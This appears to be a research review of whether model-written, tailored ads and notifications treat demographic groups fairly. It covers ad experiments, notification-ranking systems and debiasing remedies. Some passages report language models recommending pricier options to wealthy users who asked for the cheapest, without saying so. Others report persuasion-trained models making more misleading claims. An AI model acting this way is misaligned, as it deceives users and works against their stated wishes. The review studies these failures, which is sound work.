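El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, ran model-written ads on Meta's platforms. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B wrote 780 short ads for 20 articles in the Guardian, a British newspaper. Sixty ads were for everyone, and the other 720 were for women, men, people aged 18 to 24 or people aged 55 and over. The models tailored ads in three ways:

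- Linguistic tailoring changes the tone or addresses the group directly, as in "Fellow adventurers (55+)".
- Conceptual tailoring adds a theme that is not in the article, such as nostalgia for older readers.
- Contextual tailoring picks out parts of the article, such as the physical challenge of a hike for men and the scenery for women.

GPT-4o scored the ads, and the researchers used the highest-scoring ones for a single article about a hike across Corsica. They ran a separate test for each group in the UK, comparing five ads with the same picture. Each ad reached between 482 and 816 people. The table shows the share of those people who engaged with the ad, for example by liking or sharing it.

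| Ad | Women | Men | Ages 18–24 | Ages 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only, no text | 26% | 21% | 24% | 13% |
| Text for everyone | 21% | 22% | 20% | 19% |
| Linguistic tailoring | 27% | 20% | 26% | 14% |
| Conceptual tailoring | 26% | 24% | 22% | 20% |
| Contextual tailoring | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |

El Fraihi and colleagues conclude that tailoring did not reliably raise engagement, but their statistical model compares each ad with the picture-only version, and its main estimates apply only to young men. Linguistic tailoring did 6 points better than the general text among women and among young people, and 5 points worse among older people. In a simple test on the published percentages, each of these differences is significant at the 5% level, but none is significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 12 comparisons between tailored and general text.

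The paper's one significant result is that linguistic tailoring reduced engagement among older adults, compared with no text. But in the table, older adults engaged slightly more with the linguistic ad (14%) than with the picture alone (13%). The statistical model seems to combine all four tests, so its data on older adults may include people who saw an ad that began with "Women" or "Men".

The test was also too small to rule out useful gains. With about 640 people per ad and engagement near 20%, a gap had to be about 6 percentage points or more for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

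These ads were about the length of a long notification, but people saw them while scrolling through a feed. A notification interrupts people, so they may react more strongly if it addresses them by age.

### Why Meta's split test is not a true experiment

Meta's tool randomly assigns each user to one of the ads, but many users never see their assigned ad. Each time there is space for an ad, Meta holds an auction that favours ads it predicts the user is likely to respond to. That prediction depends partly on the ad's text, so two ads can reach different kinds of people.

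Suppose keen walkers engage with any hiking ad at a rate of 30%, and everyone else at 10%. Meta shows ad X to an audience that is 70% keen walkers and ad Y to one that is 50% keen walkers. X's engagement rate is then 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% = 24%, and Y's is 20%, even though each person would have been equally likely to engage with either ad.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, all but one of whom work for Meta, measured how often the audiences compared in Meta's ad tests differ (*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, 2025). Across 181,890 split tests, 22% of the differences in user characteristics exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In Meta's other kind of test, which compares people who can see a campaign with people who can't, only 0.16% did.

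Many of the split tests also varied the budget or the intended audience. When these settings matched, the share fell to 14.4% for ads meant to produce purchases or similar actions, and to about 5% for ads meant only to be seen. El Fraihi and colleagues matched their settings but asked Meta to maximise engagement, which let it look for people likely to respond. They acknowledge that their results therefore combine the effects of text and delivery. *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* (Cornil, Boegershausen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 published studies of this kind and found that most were wrongly presented as randomised experiments.

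A company that sends notifications can avoid this problem because it controls who receives them. It can choose the recipients first, assign the wording at random and then count everyone who received each version.

### Stated preferences and changes in delivery

El Fraihi and colleagues also asked 800 people, 200 from each group, to choose between the four ads with text. Women, men and young people most often picked the ad with text written for everyone as the most appealing. In the live test, that ad had the lowest engagement of all five ads among women and young people.

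The preference for general text is weaker than it looks, because the people who chose tailored ads were divided among three of them. Among young people, 37% chose the general text and 57% chose one of the tailored ads.

When older people were asked which ad would appeal to people like them, 37.5% chose the linguistic ad, but only 22.5% found it the most appealing themselves. A company that asks older customers what their peers like could therefore end up sending notifications that few of them want.

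In a third experiment, the researchers let Meta show the ads to anyone in the UK. The picture-only ad reached an audience that was 62.7% men. Adding text addressed to women cut the share of men to 54.4%. Contextual tailoring for young people raised the share aged 18 to 24 from 40.9% to 49.1%.

Tailoring for older people had the opposite effect. The share aged 55 and over fell from 14.1% to about 8% with linguistic or conceptual tailoring, and hardly changed with contextual tailoring.

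Tailoring could leave some users with fewer notifications if the system scores finished messages for each user and sends only those above a cut-off. For example, the scoring model might predict few clicks from older users on messages about age, so fewer of their messages would pass. Tailoring cannot have this effect in a system that chooses the recipient before writing the text.

### Evidence from controlled studies

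Some laboratory studies have found clear benefits from tailoring. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises four by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which tailored messages from ChatGPT influenced people more than generic ones did.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found only a small gain from personalisation. Its three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with a language model. Using information about the person shifted opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and by less than 1 point with every method tested. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. The gain from personal information might be different in notifications,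 because a model in a conversation can also learn about the person from their replies.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested texts closer to notifications in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant saw six posts of up to 280 characters for cancer charities and could donate part of a 10-cent bonus. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different person. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts each participant saw, and people wrote the rest.

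In the second experiment, each matched post received 13.7% of the bonus on average and each generic post 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Matching produced no significant gain in the first experiment. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so the gain in the second may have come from the new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves, or from chance.

Poor matches had a clearer effect on how readers rated the posts by GPT-4.5. On a scale from −1 for a dislike to 1 for a like, the averages in the second experiment were 0.68 for matched posts, 0.65 for generic ones and 0.46 for mismatched ones. A correct guess therefore gained 0.03, which could be due to chance, while a wrong guess lost 0.19. On these figures, tailoring improves the average only if the system guesses correctly more than 86% of the time:

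0.19 / (0.19 + 0.03) ≈ 0.86

The real threshold is probably lower, because few systems would get nearly everything about a person wrong. The losses would still fall mainly on people who don't fit the pattern the system expects, such as a young man whose name is common among older women.

*Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (Jeunen and Wheeler, 2025) reports the largest trial with real app messages, which covered push notifications, emails and in-app messages for a tax-filing app. Jeunen and Wheeler, who work for Aampe, split 6.4 million users equally between the app's usual rules and Aampe's system, which chooses the time, channel and wording for each person. Aampe's system led to 21% fewer email unsubscribes. Users in that half also filed earlier, although the other half had caught up by the deadline.

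The trial cannot show whether wording helped, because the system also changed timing and channel. Jeunen and Wheeler say that message frequency was stable, but later credit the system with "fewer total interventions", so lower volume might partly explain the outcome. They give no results by user group.

### What a model learns from clicks

Training on clicks has a better-documented effect than tailoring. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model that suggests new versions of advertisers' text. The team trained a reward model on pairs of texts for the same ad to give a higher score to the one with the higher click-through rate. They then trained AdLlama to write text that scored highly.

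In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, compared with a model that only imitated selected ads. The same relative gain would have added only about 1.3 points to engagement in the test by El Fraihi and colleagues, far too little for them to detect.

As with PushGen's reward model, each pair has the same winner for all users, so the group that sees an ad most often has the most influence over which one wins. Jiang and colleagues compare results between advertisers, not user groups, so their trial does not show whether any group lost out.

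Training only on winning messages can also turn a modest preference into a uniform style. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write competing sales pitches for 20 simulated customers. They trained each model on the pitch that most customers preferred and discarded the other. If 12 of the 20 always preferred a bold pitch and the other eight a plain one, every training example would be bold, and the model would never learn from the plain pitches that 40% of its audience wanted.

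El and Zou focused mainly on honesty. After this training, the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% for one model and from 2.28% to 2.41% for another. They also tested election messages, social media posts and a second training method. Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

Training used simulated audiences, but in a test with real people, they also preferred one trained model's product descriptions, choosing the new version over the original 56.2% of the time.

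Hackenburg and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in conversations between models and people. Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of openly available models and 0.63 points to that of commercial ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also made the models' claims less accurate. A notification system that picks the message predicted to get the most clicks works similarly, although a 12-word message has less room for false claims.

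A message that works best overall can still work badly for some users. Yan's *Push Notifications* summarises a study in which a wellbeing app sent people either general tips or messages based on their own data. The tips did better overall, but they reduced activity among the most active users, who responded well to the personalised messages. The study compared people by how much they used the app, so it doesn't show whether the same happens with age or gender.

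### Messages that disappear too early

A system learns only from the messages it sends. Suppose 5% of older customers click on "Lantern Kitchen is open until 11" and 4% click on "Last orders at Lantern Kitchen!" If the app sends each message to 100 older customers, there is about a 30% chance that the better one will get fewer clicks. If the app then stops sending the better message, it will never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

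The same can happen to a whole group. UBC Sauder, the business school that employs some of the researchers behind the review of split tests, says that if women don't click on certain ads, advertising platforms' algorithms show them those ads even less. Women who would have liked a later version of an ad may never see it.

Some systems, such as Aampe's, keep trying options whose results are still uncertain. Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama in a single round on past ads, and they acknowledge that it could not discover new styles by experimenting. None of these studies measures how often a live notification system drops a message that a particular group would have preferred.

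### Do some groups respond more to pressure?

Suppose instead that older customers open the urgent message 5% of the time and the calm one 4% of the time, while younger customers open the calm one 5% of the time and the urgent one 4%. A ranking model that uses each customer's age and always picks the message with more predicted clicks will send the urgent message to every older customer and the calm one to every younger customer, even though the two messages' open rates differ by only one percentage point within each group.

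This follows from how such a ranker works, but there is little evidence that groups differ in this way. In the donation experiments, people who were more religious gave more, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.17, while age was almost unrelated to giving. A system that learned from donations might therefore send religious people more appeals, but their generosity towards cancer charities doesn't show that they are more susceptible to pressure.

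*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study in which the effect of deceptive model-written arguments depended on how much people knew about the topic and how involved they were in it. If that also applies to sales messages, new customers might be easier to mislead about a closing time than regular ones. Whether new customers are also older or poorer than regular ones depends on the app.

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested ads based on authority, popularity, reasoning and scarcity with 800 people, who preferred the model-written ads to human-written ones 59.1% of the time. The ads used general principles of persuasion and were not tailored to individuals, so a company can put effective pressure on its customers without personal data.

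### Why small groups are hard to learn about

Even a company that wants to know what each group prefers may not have enough data. The number of users who need to receive each message is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two click-through rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 5% and 4%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) / 0.0001, or about 6,700 users per message.

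If the company sends the messages to a random sample of all its users, only some of them will belong to the group it wants to study. The total number of users it needs therefore grows as the group gets smaller:

| Group's share of users | Users needed to compare two messages |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13,400 |
| 50% | 26,800 |
| 10% | 134,000 |
| 1% | 1,340,000 |

A test with 13,400 users would reliably find the better message for users as a whole. A group that makes up 10% of those users would have only about 670 people per message, and the chance of detecting the same difference in that group would be about 14%. The company might then conclude that the group has no preference and send it the overall winner.

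Kuaishou could easily reach 134,000 people, but a local delivery app may not have that many customers. If the app also writes new text for each restaurant every day, it won't send most messages often enough to test them separately. It would have to compare styles, such as urgent and calm, across many messages.

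## Do some groups get more notifications, or different offers?

A notification system can send one group more messages than another without anyone intending it. No public audit of model-written notifications appears to measure how often different groups receive them. The evidence about offers is better. Language models that choose products for people tend to recommend more expensive ones to users who seem wealthy, although this evidence comes from assistants answering requests, not from notifications.

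An auditor should count offers and reminders separately, because a group that gets more notifications is not always better off. Customers lose money when they miss a half-price offer, but are hardly affected by missing the fourth reminder of the week.

### One threshold for everyone

A threshold for predicted clicks, like the one Instagram used for its daily digests, can be the same for everyone while the predictions are less accurate for some groups.

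Suppose the food-delivery app has five possible notifications a week for each customer and a threshold of 3%. Groups A and B are equally likely to click, but the model's predictions for group B are a fifth too low. This could happen if group B speaks Bengali and rarely opened the app's early, clumsy Bengali messages.

| True chance of a click | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B |
|---|---|---|
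| 5% | 5% | 4% |
| 4% | 4% | 3.2% |
| 3.5% | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| 3.2% | 3.2% | 2.56% |
| 2% | 2% | 1.6% |

Customers in group A get four notifications and those in group B get two, so an error of one fifth halves the number of messages group B receives. Click-through rates would be about 3.9% for group A and 4.5% for group B, because only the best messages for group B pass the threshold. A manager looking at these rates might miss the problem and conclude that the system serves group B especially well.

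Other systems share out a limited number of notifications. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of optimisation methods, expresses this as:

maximise Σ r × z, subject to Σ c × z ≤ B

For each combination of user, message and time, z is 1 if the system sends the message and 0 if it doesn't. Sending the message has a predicted value r and a cost c, and the total budget is B. The system can also add a limit for each user.

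Suppose the budget covers six notifications, split between one customer from group A and one from group B. With accurate predictions, each customer gets three, and the expected total is 0.25 clicks. With the predictions in the table, A's customer gets four and B's gets two, and the expected total is 0.247 clicks. Group B loses a third of its notifications, but total clicks fall by only about 1%, which the company would probably never notice.

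### Duolingo's daily reminder

Duolingo's 2020 bandit algorithm changes which practice reminder learners get each day, not how many they get.

Duolingo's system first rules out templates that don't apply. Some are only for learners who have bet in the app on keeping up their daily practice streak, and others only make sense on Mondays. It then scores the remaining templates by how many learners completed a lesson after receiving them. Duolingo Research's published dataset records whether they did so within two hours.

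Duolingo compares each template only with others sent to the same type of learner, because committed learners often practise whatever message they get. Suppose committed learners complete a lesson 60% of the time and new learners 10%. If templates were ranked by completion rate alone, one that reached 61% among committed learners would rank above one that reached 13% among new learners, even though the first adds one percentage point and the second adds three.

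The algorithm also lowers the score of any template the learner has seen recently. This penalty fades along the forgetting curve Duolingo uses to measure how well people remember words. Suppose a template normally scores 3 points but loses 2 just after use, and the penalty halves every ten days. Its score is 1 at first, 2 after ten days and 2.5 after twenty. A template worth 1.5 points would score higher for the first four days.

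Duolingo reports that the algorithm was especially good at bringing new learners back, but doesn't give results by age, gender or income. The algorithm counts a reminder as successful only if the learner practises within two hours, which could favour people with free time when the reminder arrives. If a nurse reads the reminder at work and practises five hours later, it counts as a failure, so the algorithm learns less about which messages suit people who work shifts.

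### Instagram's changing rules

Predicted clicks are a poor guide to whether a notification makes a difference. Meta found that many of the active users who received Instagram's daily digests would have seen the same stories anyway. In 2022, it described a replacement that estimates uplift, the change in a person's behaviour caused by the notification:

uplift = P(active if sent) − P(active if not sent)

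If a notification raises one person's chance of using Instagram from 60% to 61% and another's from 10% to 14%, the second person gets priority because the uplift is four percentage points rather than one. To train the model, Meta dropped half of the eligible notifications at random and compared the results. The system now sends a fixed share of notifications, choosing those with the highest predicted uplift. Meta sent substantially fewer digests than under the old rule, with no decline in engagement.

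Choosing who gets Instagram digests by predicted uplift, meaning how much a notification changes what a person does, should shift digests from frequent users to occasional ones. If older people use Instagram less, they may get a larger share of digests than before, but Meta published no figures by age or any other demographic attribute. Wrong uplift predictions could disadvantage a group just as wrong click predictions could, and they are harder to detect because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the notification.

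Meta's 2025 framework adds the penalties for repetition described earlier. The system then sends the highest-ranked candidate that passes a quality bar. Meta reports that this reduced the number of notifications and raised the click-through rate.

The penalties could have a greater effect on people with few connections. Someone who follows hundreds of accounts usually has a candidate from a different author, while someone who follows five has mostly repeats. In the earlier example, repetition cut a score from 0.50 to 0.21. If the minimum score for sending a notification were 0.30, the second person would get nothing. Some people would welcome that, but others might miss the few updates they wanted.

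Language models had no part in this framework. Meta mentioned using them to rephrase notifications only as a longer-term possibility.

### A different daily limit for each person

LinkedIn used to apply the same limit on daily notifications to every member. In *Personalized Treatment Selection using Causal Heterogeneity*, LinkedIn's researchers gave random samples of members different limits for two weeks and used software to find segments whose visits responded differently to the limits. They then chose a limit for each segment to maximise visits, while restricting any fall in the click-through rate or rise in the number of people turning notifications off.

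They compared these limits with two simpler schemes, in which staff set limits based on how often members visited. The table shows changes relative to using the same limit for everyone.

| Measure | Limits chosen by software | Higher limits set by staff | Lower limits set by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | +1.39% | +1.31% | +0.54% |
| Notifications sent | +1.64% | +6.62% | +3.07% |
| Click-through rate | −1.24% | −1.73% | −1.18% |
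| Notifications turned off | no significant change | +9.23% | no significant change |

The limits set by the software led to slightly more visits than the higher limits set by staff, and added a quarter as many notifications. People clearly differ in how many notifications they will tolerate.

The researchers argue that varying the limit could help under-represented groups, because a single limit mainly reflects what suits the majority. This is plausible, but they report no results by demographic group. Their restrictions applied to all members combined, so more people in one group could turn notifications off if fewer did in others. They also preferred fewer, larger segments, which gave more reliable estimates. A small group with different preferences could therefore get a limit that suits the rest of its segment.

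### Systems that choose their own moment

Newer systems have more freedom over when to send messages. The one at Douyin, which has more than a billion users, has no fixed daily budget. As Zhang and colleagues describe, it tries to maximise the sum of future rewards:

R = Σ (r⁺ − λ × r⁻)

The positive reward, r⁺, is for a user becoming active, and the negative reward, r⁻, is for a user turning notifications off. The weight λ sets how much r⁻ matters compared with r⁺. In an online test, the system increased the number of days users were active by 0.28% and reduced the rate at which they turned notifications off by 1.9%.

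With this formula, the system could send more notifications to people who don't know how to turn them off. Suppose λ is 1, and a notification raises a person's chance of becoming active by 0.4 percentage points but has a 0.5% chance of making them turn notifications off. The net value is −0.1 points, so the system doesn't send it. If another person is just as annoyed but can't find the setting, the net value is +0.4 points, and the system sends the notification. If older users have more trouble with phone settings, they could get more unwanted notifications. Zhang and colleagues don't test this.

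The system has fixed pauses after each notification and each visit, but they last only minutes, so a night-time limit for minors would need a separate rule.

Aampe's software, which uses demographics, also decides how often to message each person. Jeunen and colleagues tested it for 11 months on 8.8 million inactive users of a delivery app, with 90% assigned to Aampe's system and 10% to the app's usual messages. While marketing staff were managing the system, it led to 65.3% more days on which people opened the app from a notification, but only 0.3% more days with an order or similar action.

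Jeunen and colleagues don't report how many notifications each side of the trial sent, so part of the rise in opens could come from sending more notifications. They also give no results by age, gender or income. The trial therefore can't show whether the system sent more messages to some groups, although the system had the information to do so.

### What audits have measured

The closest published evidence on differences between groups is about advertisements. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) recorded which ads people saw and classed some of them as problematic. Problematic ads made up 12% of all ads seen by White, non-Hispanic men born in 1980 or later without a college degree. The share was 5.1 percentage points higher for people born before 1980, after accounting for gender, ethnicity and education.

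Facebook's ad system, like many notification systems, uses predicted responses to decide what to show. But the ads came from many companies, and the study measured the share of problematic ads rather than the total number of ads people saw. The study shows that exposure to problematic ads can differ by age, but not that older people get more notifications.

An audit of notifications would also have to include people who never receive any. LinkedIn and Douyin both measured how many people turned notifications off, but neither published the figures by demographic group. Suppose the delivery app announces a discount only by notification, and 80% of younger customers but only 60% of older customers allow notifications. Even if the app sends the discount to everyone it can, a smaller share of older customers will receive it. An audit based only on delivered messages would miss this difference.

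### Dearer flights for wealthier users

A personal assistant that messages people without being asked could choose which offer to send, as well as when to send it and how to word it. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested how assistants choose offers when they know something about the user. The researchers, from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, ran 325,000 trials with 13 models.

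They invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each assistant could look up this information before recommending five options from a fixed list of 200. The flights, between Denver and Chicago, cost between $91 and $883. A typical request was simply "I have a meeting in Chicago", so a difference in recommendations had to come from the user's information or from chance. The researchers measured the gap as:

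gap = average price recommended to wealthy users − average price recommended to poorer users

Eight of the 13 models recommended dearer options to wealthy users in every type of purchase with enough valid results. These are the gaps for three of the models:

| Model | Flights | Flights when the user asked for the cheapest | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $20 | $284 |
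| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $208 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $21 | $191 |

Recommended prices changed more for wealthy users than for poorer users. Compared with flights recommended without any user information, those recommended to wealthy users cost $85 more on average, and those recommended to poorer users cost $51 less. Recommended insurance cost $172 more for wealthy users and $14 less for poorer users.

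When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that a wealthy traveller might prefer a direct flight or a better seat, but point out that this does not justify a more expensive recommendation when the user has asked for the cheapest option. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else. Giving a maximum price in dollars worked better than using the word "cheapest", and nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

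*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found similar behaviour in an older model, GPT-3.5, when it repeated an earlier experiment on sponsored flights 1,200 times. The user's wealth strongly affected how often the model recommended the sponsored flight, while the booking site's commission had almost no effect.

These results apply most directly when a language model chooses what a notification promotes, as it can at Kuaishou. Such a model might tell Amina about the £8.50 dumplings and a lawyer across town about a £40 tasting menu. But people who receive notifications haven't asked for anything, so it is harder to say that an expensive recommendation goes against their wishes.

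The study used invented users who were each either clearly wealthy or clearly poor, which probably makes the gaps larger than they would be among real customers. OpenAI said that the version of ChatGPT tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026).

### Does a fuller profile widen the gap?

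Two studies of film and music recommendations are related to this question, but neither answers it. *PerFairX* (Sah, 2025) compared the recommendations ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave in response to a neutral request and to one that described the user's personality. Its main measure was how much the probability of a recommendation differed between demographic groups, with 0 meaning no difference. For films, adding personality raised this measure from 0.679 to 0.825 for ChatGPT and from 0.237 to 0.726 for DeepSeek. The music results were similar.

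The study used only five user profiles for films and five for music. The neutral figures are also hard to explain. The published neutral prompt is a request for 15 popular titles "suitable for a general audience", with no information about the user. If everyone's request was identical, any difference between groups should have come from chance, and a gap of 0.679 is far too large for that. Sah describes ChatGPT as slightly fairer between groups, although DeepSeek's gaps are smaller in every comparison. These figures can't support the claim that fuller profiles increase unfairness.

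*FairEval* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2025) added identities such as a religion, gender or occupation to requests from fans of a particular director or singer. Like FaiRLLM, it measured how much each list of recommendations overlapped with the list for a neutral request. Religion made the most difference. For Gemini 1.5 Flash's music recommendations, the overlap ranged from 0.068 to 0.416 across religions, but only from 0.537 to 0.576 across genders.

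A change in the list doesn't show that the recommendations got worse. The main results also come from varying one attribute at a time, so they don't show what happens as a profile becomes more detailed.

FairEval's personality score is not very informative either, because it can be close to 1 even when differences are large. The score is 1 minus the average distance of each overlap from the mean, and both models scored above 0.94. The same formula would give at least 0.85 for the religion results just described, which are the most unequal in the study.

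The flight study provides better evidence, because it varied how much of the user's inbox the assistants were given. With only the subject lines, none of the 13 models showed a significant gap. With two full emails, the gap was $248 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $175 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the full inbox, the gaps fell to $59 and $91.

More information therefore doesn't always mean a wider gap. When limited to two emails, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose ones about the user's finances in 97% of trials, and Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the rest of the inbox diluted this information. A notification prompt is usually short, so it may resemble the two emails more than the full inbox. A prompt with only a customer's last two orders, both expensive, could have a stronger effect than one with a year of mixed orders.

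Removing the financial details reduced the more capable models' flight gaps to about $20 or less. Removing employment instead left most of the gap in place, and it widened GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. A delivery app that deletes job titles from its prompts but keeps each customer's average spending probably won't make its offers more equal.

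## How can the text generator be made more even-handed?

A company can change the information in the prompt, the instructions, the finished draft or the model itself. Leaving information out of the prompt costs least and has the most predictable effect. Tests of the other remedies have given mixed results. Those tests covered recommendations, decisions about people, and persuasive messages several times as long as a notification, but none used notifications.

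### Leave the group out of the prompt

The food-delivery app could delete the gender and age fields from its prompts so that the model could no longer respond to them. Kuaishou's PushGen goes further by giving its generator no information about the recipient.

Deleting demographic fields doesn't remove other details that hint at the same traits. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave five fairly small models conversations that hinted at the user's race, gender or age without naming it. For example, one user mentioned a Kwanzaa celebration, and another asked about playground games. The models then recommended five films. Compared with a similar conversation without hints, hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was White changed no model's recommendations.

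Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a person who has just mentioned Kwanzaa might want a film about it. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the topic from the group. But a year of Amina's orders contains similar hints, which stay in the prompt when the app deletes her gender.

First names are easy to remove, because the model can write "Hi {name}" and ordinary software can fill in the name afterwards. Other clues to identity need more judgement, because the text sometimes depends on them. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* describes a system that rewrites a chatbot request before answering it, removing identity details unless the answer depends on them. The rewritten requests matched human judgements 98.8% of the time. Notifications should be easier. Other software uses Amina's orders to choose Lantern Kitchen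 before the model writes about it, so the prompt may not need to include her orders.

Writing without identity cues makes the message less tailored. In French, the model would also have to avoid adjectives that agree with the reader's gender, such as "prêt" and "prête" (ready). Like the chatbot advice described earlier, messages written without these cues may suit more advantaged groups best.

### Tell the model to ignore the group

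Adding a sentence such as "Do not let the customer's gender affect the message" to the prompt takes almost no effort. Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, tested three such instructions on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

Each prompt listed ten jobs or news articles from a real person's history and asked for five more titles. There were 300 people for jobs and 300 for news. The neutral prompt called the person "this user". Other versions replaced this with "him", "her" or "them", or with a role that suggests an age, such as "a senior citizen". The instructions were:

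- **Role:** act as an unbiased system that does not discriminate.
- **General:** reflect on possible biases and make the recommendations fair to every group.
- **Specific:** do the same, but with gender or age named as the bias to avoid.

As in FaiRLLM, the researchers measured how much each group's list overlapped with the neutral list. For the job test, the table shows the difference in overlap between the groups with the most and the least, so 0 is the fairest possible score.

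| Instruction | Gemma, gender | Llama, gender | Mistral, gender | Gemma, age | Llama, age | Mistral, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.106 | 0.571 | 0.504 | 0.354 |
| Role | 0.167 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.366 | 0.337 | 0.370 |
| General | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.129 | 0.467 | 0.139 | 0.286 |
| Specific | 0.180 | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.360 | 0.191 | 0.293 |

Rotar and colleagues report that instructions improved fairness by up to 74%. That figure is the best single result, for Llama with the general instruction when groups were compared by age, and it is based on the standard deviation across groups instead of the range. In the table, instructions reduced the age gap in eight of nine cases but widened the gender gap in seven of nine. Gemma's gender gap roughly tripled whichever instruction was used, although it was small to begin with.

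The 74% improvement came with less accurate recommendations. The researchers measured accuracy by how closely the recommended titles resembled jobs that each person later applied for. Averaged over the four age roles, Llama's score fell from 0.413 to 0.368 with the general instruction. However, the paper's text and the column labels in its accuracy table conflict about which prompt did worst. The 0.368 figure follows the text; if the labels are right, the score fell to 0.293.

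A small gap between groups doesn't guarantee good recommendations. In the news test, mentioning any age role changed the list almost completely. Every group's list was equally unlike the neutral one, so the gaps between age roles were close to 0.

Naming an attribute in an instruction can make a model give it more weight. When the specific instruction mentioned gender and the prompt said "her", the models recommended more news about women's achievements and women's sport. The lists for "him" and "them" hardly changed. A notification system with the same instruction might tell women about Lantern Kitchen's female chef and tell men about the dumplings.

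Telling a model to ignore information is also different from withholding it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two for yes-or-no decisions about people. Telling a Qwen model and a GPT model to ignore race and gender mostly reduced the differences between groups, but moved the answers further from those the models gave without the information. Suppose a model says yes 60% of the time when it doesn't know the person's gender, 57% for women and 63% for men. If an instruction raises both to 75%, the gap is gone, but both groups get a yes more often than they would if the model didn't know their gender. In the same way, an instruction to ignore gender could make notifications stiffer for women and men alike.

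In the film test, Yan and colleagues also told models to ignore demographics. The instruction had little effect, and in three of six tests on Mistral it moved the recommendations slightly towards the group the model was supposed to ignore.

Giving the model a persona, such as "a friendly neighbour", is no better as a remedy. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, found that personas changed the overall tone of three models' text but not the disparity between groups. If messages to women were already warmer than messages to men, making every message warmer doesn't close the gap.

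### Use fixed text for sensitive messages

For some notifications, the company may not want any variation. If a card payment fails, a model could write sympathetically to one customer and sternly to another based on their inferred income. A template such as "Your payment failed. Please update your card" prevents this.

Even when people write the templates, an algorithm like Aampe's or Duolingo's can learn to send one mainly to women and another mainly to men. A template can also contain its author's stereotypes.

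Having people write the notifications mainly takes staff time, including time for translation. Human writers couldn't keep up with Kuaishou's new videos, but they could easily cover failed payments, refunds and health warnings. A company could also have a language model write 20 versions of a message without any customer information, let staff reject the bad ones and then stop generating new text.

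### Rewrite the draft

Rewriting the generated messages works even when the company buys its model from a supplier and can't change it. Software can replace particular words, or another language model can edit the whole message.

Replacing words can improve a score without improving the text. Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, edited 660 pairs of climate messages from the earlier audit, each with one for a man and one for a woman. Rule-based changes to words that affect the PBI cut the average gap between the two messages from 0.727 to 0.309. But an LLM judge's average rating of how much the messages differed in assertiveness, certainty, directness and warmth rose from 1.05 to 1.16 on a scale from 0 to 3. Two other judges that had no part in the editing also found an increase.

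Much of what these edits removed was probably chance variation rather than bias. The gap of 0.727 ignores which group scored higher. When Islam took that into account, messages for men scored only 0.138 higher on average. The edits also leave differences in warmth in place, because the PBI doesn't measure warmth.

Islam then tried a more careful method. A small model rewrote each message in a pair to sound more like the other, and a larger model accepted at most one of the two edits, and only if it made the pair more alike. The edit also had to keep at least 60% of the wording, stay close to the original length and not widen the PBI gap by more than 0.10. The method changed 242 of the 660 pairs. A separate judge, Gemma 4, found 26 of these pairs more alike overall, 5 less alike and 211 unchanged. Islam notes that such small changes may make no difference to a reader.

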